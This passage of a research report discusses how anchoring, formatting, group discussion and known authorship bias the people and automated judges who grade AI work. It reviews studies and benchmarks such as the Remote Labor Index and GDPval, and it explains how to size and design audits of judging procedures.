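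Juries that agreed on how much punishment a company deserved still awarded very different amounts. Among the 90 juries that chose a rating of exactly 4 ("substantial" punishment), the middle 80% of awards ranged from $200,000 to $5 million.

The analysis leaves out 108 juries that failed to agree on one or both answers in time. Exxon, which like any large company had an interest in limiting punitive damages, supported the research, though the paper says the conclusions are the researchers' own. The study has no correct award to compare the verdicts with, so it can't rule out that the jurors learned something from one another and that the higher awards were better.

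If a panel that grades AI outputs behaves similarly, discussion might move a grade on a five-point scale by a fraction of a point, which would matter mainly near a cutoff. The effect could be much larger if the panel estimates something with no upper limit, such as the financial damage a model's advice on fraud could do.

### Comparing AI work with human work

Several projects have people judge AI systems' work on tasks from ordinary jobs. They deal with the lack of a fixed reference point in different ways.

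In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animations, floor plans and data visualisations. A grader sees the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, then decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good, and explains the decision in writing. Three people grade each item independently, with up to 20 minutes each, and the majority decides.

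The freelancer's work gives graders a concrete standard, so they don't have to imagine what a good floor plan looks like. Independent voting rules out the polarisation seen in the juries, and three votes reduce the effect of one careless grader. But the graders know which version came from AI, so prejudice for or against AI could affect their votes. With only one reference, they could also mark down a good solution that takes a different approach, as sometimes happens with reference translations.

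Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They chose an overall judgment instead, which can catch such failures but leaves more room for a polished appearance to influence the verdict. When measuring cost savings, they also audited every AI result that graders had accepted. This audit catches undeserved passes but can't find good work that graders rejected.

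Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement this high can occur by chance when nearly all the work fails. The best agent in the original test, from 2025, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% would agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The graders probably weren't guessing, since many of the failures were obvious, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions become harder.

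Graders also compare pairs of AI results, with the freelancer's work alongside, and say which result is closer to something a client would accept and which is better quality. Because both come from AI, a general prejudice against AI shouldn't favour either one. In these comparisons, graders chose the same one of three options 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. The gap between 94.4% and 56.9% shows that agreement depends heavily on how close the options are.

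OpenAI's test covers office work more broadly. It has about 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts use detailed rubrics to compare AI work with a professional's, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). In one task, described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices. *GDPval* (2025), the paper on the test, released 220 of the tasks and an automated grader.

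The test uses blinded comparisons, so nobody tells the experts which version came from AI. This should reduce the influence of attitudes towards AI, although an expert may still recognise a chatbot's style. Blinding does not remove the influence of formatting, because the experts still see it. They often consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and for a client presentation they probably should. A high score may therefore reflect better content, better layout or both.

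*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used the same tasks with an automated judge. It balanced the order of the two versions, which largely cancels out position effects. The judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. The project counts a tie as a success for the AI, as the Remote Labor Index does when the AI's work matches the freelancer's. This is sensible if the question is whether AI could replace the person, but counting only outright wins would give a lower success rate from the same judgments.

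Epoch AI, a research organisation, set models tasks from its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against a rubric and applied the standards it expects of human work.

Such a standard doesn't vary with the quality of one freelancer's submission, but it depends on what Epoch's staff consider good work there, and another employer might be stricter or more lenient. With only 11 tasks, one unusual task could also noticeably change a model's average.

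The choice of cutoff affects readers' impressions. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models in October scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models, including two newer ones, met the standard for an employee. Both findings can be true because a research article can earn most of the available points and still contain a mistake that would stop an editor from publishing it.

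### Panels that decide on release

None of these studies observed a panel reviewing a developer's safety claims before release, so they provide no direct evidence on what such panels see first, whether members record their views before talking, or how they settle disagreements. Applying the jury results to these panels is an inference, and experts who can ask for more tests may behave differently from six strangers with half an hour to agree.

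The research on polarisation suggests that a panel's initial balance of opinion matters. Suppose six of seven reviewers privately think a model's safeguards are probably good enough. In discussion they will mostly hear reasons for approval, including some they hadn't thought of, and all seven may end up confident that the safeguards work, even though no one has run another test.

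## Ways to detect and reduce the effects

A company can test whether presentation influences its judges by running an experiment in their ordinary queue. Suppose it suspects that judges favor answers with bold headings. It randomly assigns each judge to one of two versions of a task that compares pairs of answers. The first version shows both answers as plain text. The second keeps the same wording but gives answer A bold headings. If judges choose A in 50% of pairs in the first version and 55% in the second, the formatting caused the 5-point increase, give or take random variation.

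The same design works for a suggested grade. Half the judges see a suggested 2 next to a response and the other half see a suggested 4. A company that switched formats in June and compared the results with May's couldn't attribute a difference to the format, because the questions, models and judges might have changed too. Random assignment also avoids the main difficulty with style control, which tries to separate formatting from quality after judges have voted.

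An audit like this measures how much a presentation changes judges' verdicts. To learn which presentation produces better verdicts, the company also needs items with known answers.

### How many judgments an audit needs

The number of judgments needed in each version, or arm, is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing answer A in the two arms. The 7.85 reflects two conventions: a 5% risk of a false alarm when the presentation makes no difference, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the bracket is almost exactly 0.5, so

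n ≈ 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570.

The audit therefore needs about 3,140 judgments in total. Smaller shifts take many more judgments to detect. For example, detecting a shift to 53%, about what the French arena data would predict for one standard deviation of extra bold type, takes about 4,360 judgments per arm.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates that showing people prefer one model 55% of the time takes about 1,000 judgments, even with 90% power. That is fewer than an audit needs, because an audit compares two uncertain percentages rather than one with a fixed 50%. Lee recommends estimating the size of the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, which seems optimistic. In the paper's example, 56% of 50 judgments favour one model, but the margin of error on such a small pilot is about 14 points either way. A company would do better to decide what size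 of shift would change its plans and make the audit big enough to detect it.

Smaller studies can easily miss real effects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the most common design at a large conference on language technology, in which three workers rate 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the rating scale, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

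All these calculations assume independent judgments, as if a different person gave each one. But someone who likes headings will probably like them in pair after pair. The usual correction multiplies the required number by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are, with 0 meaning no more alike than different people's. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of similar test prompts. The table shows what happens to the 1,570 if ρ is 0.1.

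| Judgments per person | Design effect | Judgments per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2,980 | 298 |
| 25 | 3.4 | 5,340 | 214 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 17,110 | 171 |

The last column never falls below 157 (1,570 × 0.1), however many judgments each person gives, so a team of 20 can't make up for being small by working longer. In simulations for *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), statistical power also dropped sharply when the same number of judgments came from only a few annotators. But the correction can be small, as when Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of only 1.25 while planning their experiment on emissions figures.

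A small team can instead have every judge see both formats, chosen at random for each pair. Each judge's general leanings then affect both formats about equally and mostly cancel out. However, judges may notice the changing format and guess why, and the result describes the judges who took part better than it describes judges in general.

### Judging before seeing a suggestion

If an audit shows that suggested labels sway judges, the obvious remedy is to hide each suggestion until the judge has recorded a verdict. The company can also store the judge's verdicts from before and after seeing the suggestion, and check how often the suggestion changed them.

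*WhoSaidIt*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Duolingo, describes this procedure in use. The main annotators labelled each sentence before anyone considered a model's output. A senior expert then checked a random selection of items, as well as items where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

Duolingo's team didn't test whether this reduced anchoring, and the model could still influence the labels in two ways. First, GPT-4o had helped refine the guidelines. Second, every label was a yes or a no, so correcting a label the model disputed meant switching to the model's answer. Checking only disputed labels would therefore have shifted the dataset towards the model's answers, which is a good reason to check some items at random as well.

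In a 2022 experiment, *Who Goes First?* tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output straight away, and the other eight made their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. The first group reported 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, and the second reported 65%.

The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that cutoff should be similar except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. This second group hardly ever revised a diagnosis, so most of their 15-point jump probably came from the X-rays or from chance. The flag therefore probably accounts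 for about 13 points of the first group's 28-point jump.

Diagnosing first took no extra time, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy (90%, against 91% for the other group). For the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, diagnosing first lowered accuracy from 96% to 94% when the AI was right and raised it from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. In their work on susceptibility, Röseler and colleagues suggest that a first verdict may itself become an anchor.

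*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found a larger benefit among online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave wrong advice a quarter of the time. Some people saw its advice and an explanation. Others faced an obstacle, such as having to decide first or wait for the advice. Results did not differ significantly between obstacles, so the table combines them.

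| Help available | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Advice with an obstacle | 27% | 57% |

The obstacles prevented slightly less than half of the damage from wrong advice, and they don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgments of violence risk.

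In a weaker version, the judge only has to read the response before the suggestion appears. In an experiment with about 290 people in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), those who saw an anchor before the background information gave estimates that averaged about 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value, compared with about 68% for those who saw it afterwards. The paper reports the effect as d = 0.52, although its averages and standard deviations imply a value closer to 0.8.

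### Considering the opposite

Sometimes judges have to see a number first, such as when a red-teamer submits a finding with a severity rating. The company can then ask the judges for reasons the number might be wrong. If anchoring works by bringing supporting evidence to mind, doing so should bring opposing evidence to mind too.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested whether arguing against an anchor reduces its influence. An experimenter showed 60 car mechanics and dealers a ten-year-old Opel, said he thought it should sell for either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what it was worth. Before half of the experts answered, he told them that a friend thought the price was too low (for 2,800) or too high (for 5,000), and asked them for arguments against it.

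| Suggested price | Average estimate without counterarguments | Average estimate with counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Counterarguments reduced the anchoring index from 0.47 to 0.16. However, each group had only 15 people, and the friend's remark was itself a second opinion, so the experts may have been responding partly to the friend. Among experts who heard the high price, those who gave more counterarguments tended to give lower estimates. This suggests that the arguments mattered, but the correlation was weak.

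A second experiment shows how the method can go wrong. Thirty-one students estimated the chances of two political events after seeing an anchor of 20% or 80%, which the instructions described as random. Some listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and some listed none. Listing reasons moved estimates toward the outcome the reasons supported, whichever anchor the students had seen, but did not measurably change the anchor's effect.

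The method seems to work by adding a second influence that opposes the first, and the two won't necessarily be equal. Students who saw 80% and argued against the event gave lower estimates, relative to the average for each question, than students who saw 20% and argued for it. A standard prompt such as "Why might this be less harmful than it looks?" would probably lower every grade, including those that were already right. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also warn that people may correct for an influence that didn't exist. The prompt should therefore depend on the suggestion the judge saw, and an audit should check for overcorrection. Writing out reasons takes time, so a company might reserve this method for findings that could delay a release.

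### Warnings, bonuses and page breaks

Easier measures have not worked well. Röseler (2024) reports three replications, with 657 people in total, that found no evidence that warning people about anchoring reduces it. Judges who are warned still don't know how far the number has moved them, so they don't know how much to correct.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, the preregistered study of 1,968 people, also tested remedies. It reports that debiasing reduced anchoring, as did using anchors that carry less information about the right answer. Incentives and a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect. Moving a suggested grade to the previous screen is therefore unlikely to help if the judge still reads it before grading.

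The finding on incentives conflicts with *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which found smaller effects in past experiments that offered incentives. Those experiments may have differed in other ways. For example, researchers who pay for accuracy might also prefer random anchors, which tend to have less influence. In the metastudy, researchers varied the incentives directly, so its result deserves more weight on whether paying people would reduce anchoring. However, the past experiments cover a wider range of tasks and payments, and a large enough bonus might still reduce anchoring on some tasks.

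Other evidence also suggests that bonuses do little. *Anchoring in Economics* found no discernible effect of financial incentives across its 53 studies of prices. Beck and colleagues offered a randomly chosen half of their annotators a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, and accuracy did not improve. This may be because the bonus was small and most annotators had little chance of winning it, or because they were already trying as hard as they could.

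### Order, names and separate verdicts

Showing each judge the items in a different random order, and randomising which answer appears on the left, takes almost no effort and mostly cancels out the effects of position and of earlier items. The turns within a conversation should stay in their original order.

Hiding which model wrote an answer prevents the model's reputation from affecting the verdict. Removing the name is more reliable than asking judges to ignore it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside annotator used a form that did not name the experimental condition, so the blinding did not depend on the annotator following an instruction. Without the name, judges can't check for a particular model's known faults, but that is probably an advantage when comparing models.

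Collecting both ratings and comparisons can reveal answers that people judge differently depending on which answer appears beside them. Different people should do the two tasks, and each pair needs at least three judgments (two ratings and a comparison) instead of one. The company also has to repeat some of the ratings to measure how often they differ even when the format stays the same. If comparisons contradict the ratings in 14% of pairs, but a second round of ratings contradicts the first in 12%, switching to comparisons explains very little of the disagreement. Running both methods on a sample of pairs should be enough to show whether the extra cost is worthwhile.

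Members of a panel can take a few minutes to write down their scores privately before they talk. This preserves the range of opinion and shows when discussion has made the group more extreme, as it did in the mock juries, though it doesn't prevent that. Before settling their differences, the annotators for *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* agreed on 84% of cases when choosing between two categories and 68% when choosing among five. The agreed labels alone would have hidden this disagreement. If the panel later changes its verdict, it can record which new fact or argument persuaded people.

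### Choosing judges who resist anchors

Testing applicants for susceptibility to anchoring would probably not help employers hire more resistant judges. Röseler and colleagues examined 41 studies in which 9,825 people had each answered several anchored questions. How strongly an anchor affected someone on one question was only weakly correlated with how strongly another anchor affected them on the next, with an average correlation of 0.126.

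A standard formula converts this into the reliability of a whole test with k questions:

reliability = k × 0.126 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.126).

A test of resistance to anchors with six questions, the median in these studies, has an estimated reliability of 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is a common minimum. In theory, about 17 questions would raise it to 0.7. But the studies with the highest correlations mostly seem to have measured whether people tend to give large or small numbers, rather than how much anchors influence them. For example, if every anchor on a test is too high, an applicant who always guesses low will look resistant.

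Researchers can reliably measure how far people move from their own first estimate towards someone else's advice. Röseler and colleagues regard this as a different trait from susceptibility to anchoring, because the person's first estimate is also an anchor. Following advice isn't necessarily a fault, since a good judge moves towards good advice.

Selecting judges by their attitudes to AI may be more useful. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. But the researchers did not assign those attitudes at random, and hiring only sceptics would also change whose opinions the labels represent. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would resist suggested labels better than their crowdworkers did. Training judges towards an agreed standard has better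 support than any of these ways of selecting them.

### Keeping context that helps

Hiding context also removes information. A specialist's severity rating may be the best evidence a judge has, and a sample answer may explain a rule better than a page of definitions. In the carbohydrate experiment, people who got no AI advice avoided the AI's mistakes, but they were right only 42% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw the advice immediately. A company that removed every influence might have independent judges who make more errors.

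Often the company can delay the information or show only part of it. For example, it can show the judge the specialist's rating after the judge records a first grade. It can also show an AI's search results without the AI's verdict, which worked well in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

An exemplar is harder to delay because its purpose is to guide the first judgment. The company should keep it if it makes judges more accurate on items with known answers. To test this, the company can randomly assign judges to guidelines with or without the exemplar and have both groups grade the same responses. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% requires about 1,250 independent judgments per group, and detecting a rise from 70% to 80% requires about 290.

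In the marketing-message test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 76.3% without an earlier label and 68.5% with a deliberately wrong one. This comparison measures how much harm wrong labels can do. To decide whether to keep showing real earlier labels, the company would need to test them with their usual mixture of right and wrong.

The test responses should also resemble the judges' real queue. Suppose an exemplar about a nerve agent raises accuracy on weapons cases from 70% to 80% but lowers it on fraud cases from 70% to 60%. Overall accuracy rises to 76% if 80% of the queue concerns weapons and the rest fraud, but falls to 68% if 60% concerns fraud and the rest weapons. A company that saw this pattern could add a fraud exemplar and repeat the test.

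Overall accuracy can hide a change in how strict judges are. Beck and colleagues separately counted the wrong suggestions people accepted and the correct ones they rejected, and a safety team can likewise count missed harms and false alarms separately. An example that halves missed harms may be worth keeping even if false alarms rise enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged.

The known answers must come from people who didn't rely on the exemplar, or judges will score well on the test just by copying it. Some questions, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with a grieving user, have no known answer. An audit can still show that an exemplar changes the verdicts on these questions, but someone with the authority to set the policy has to decide whether that change is wanted.
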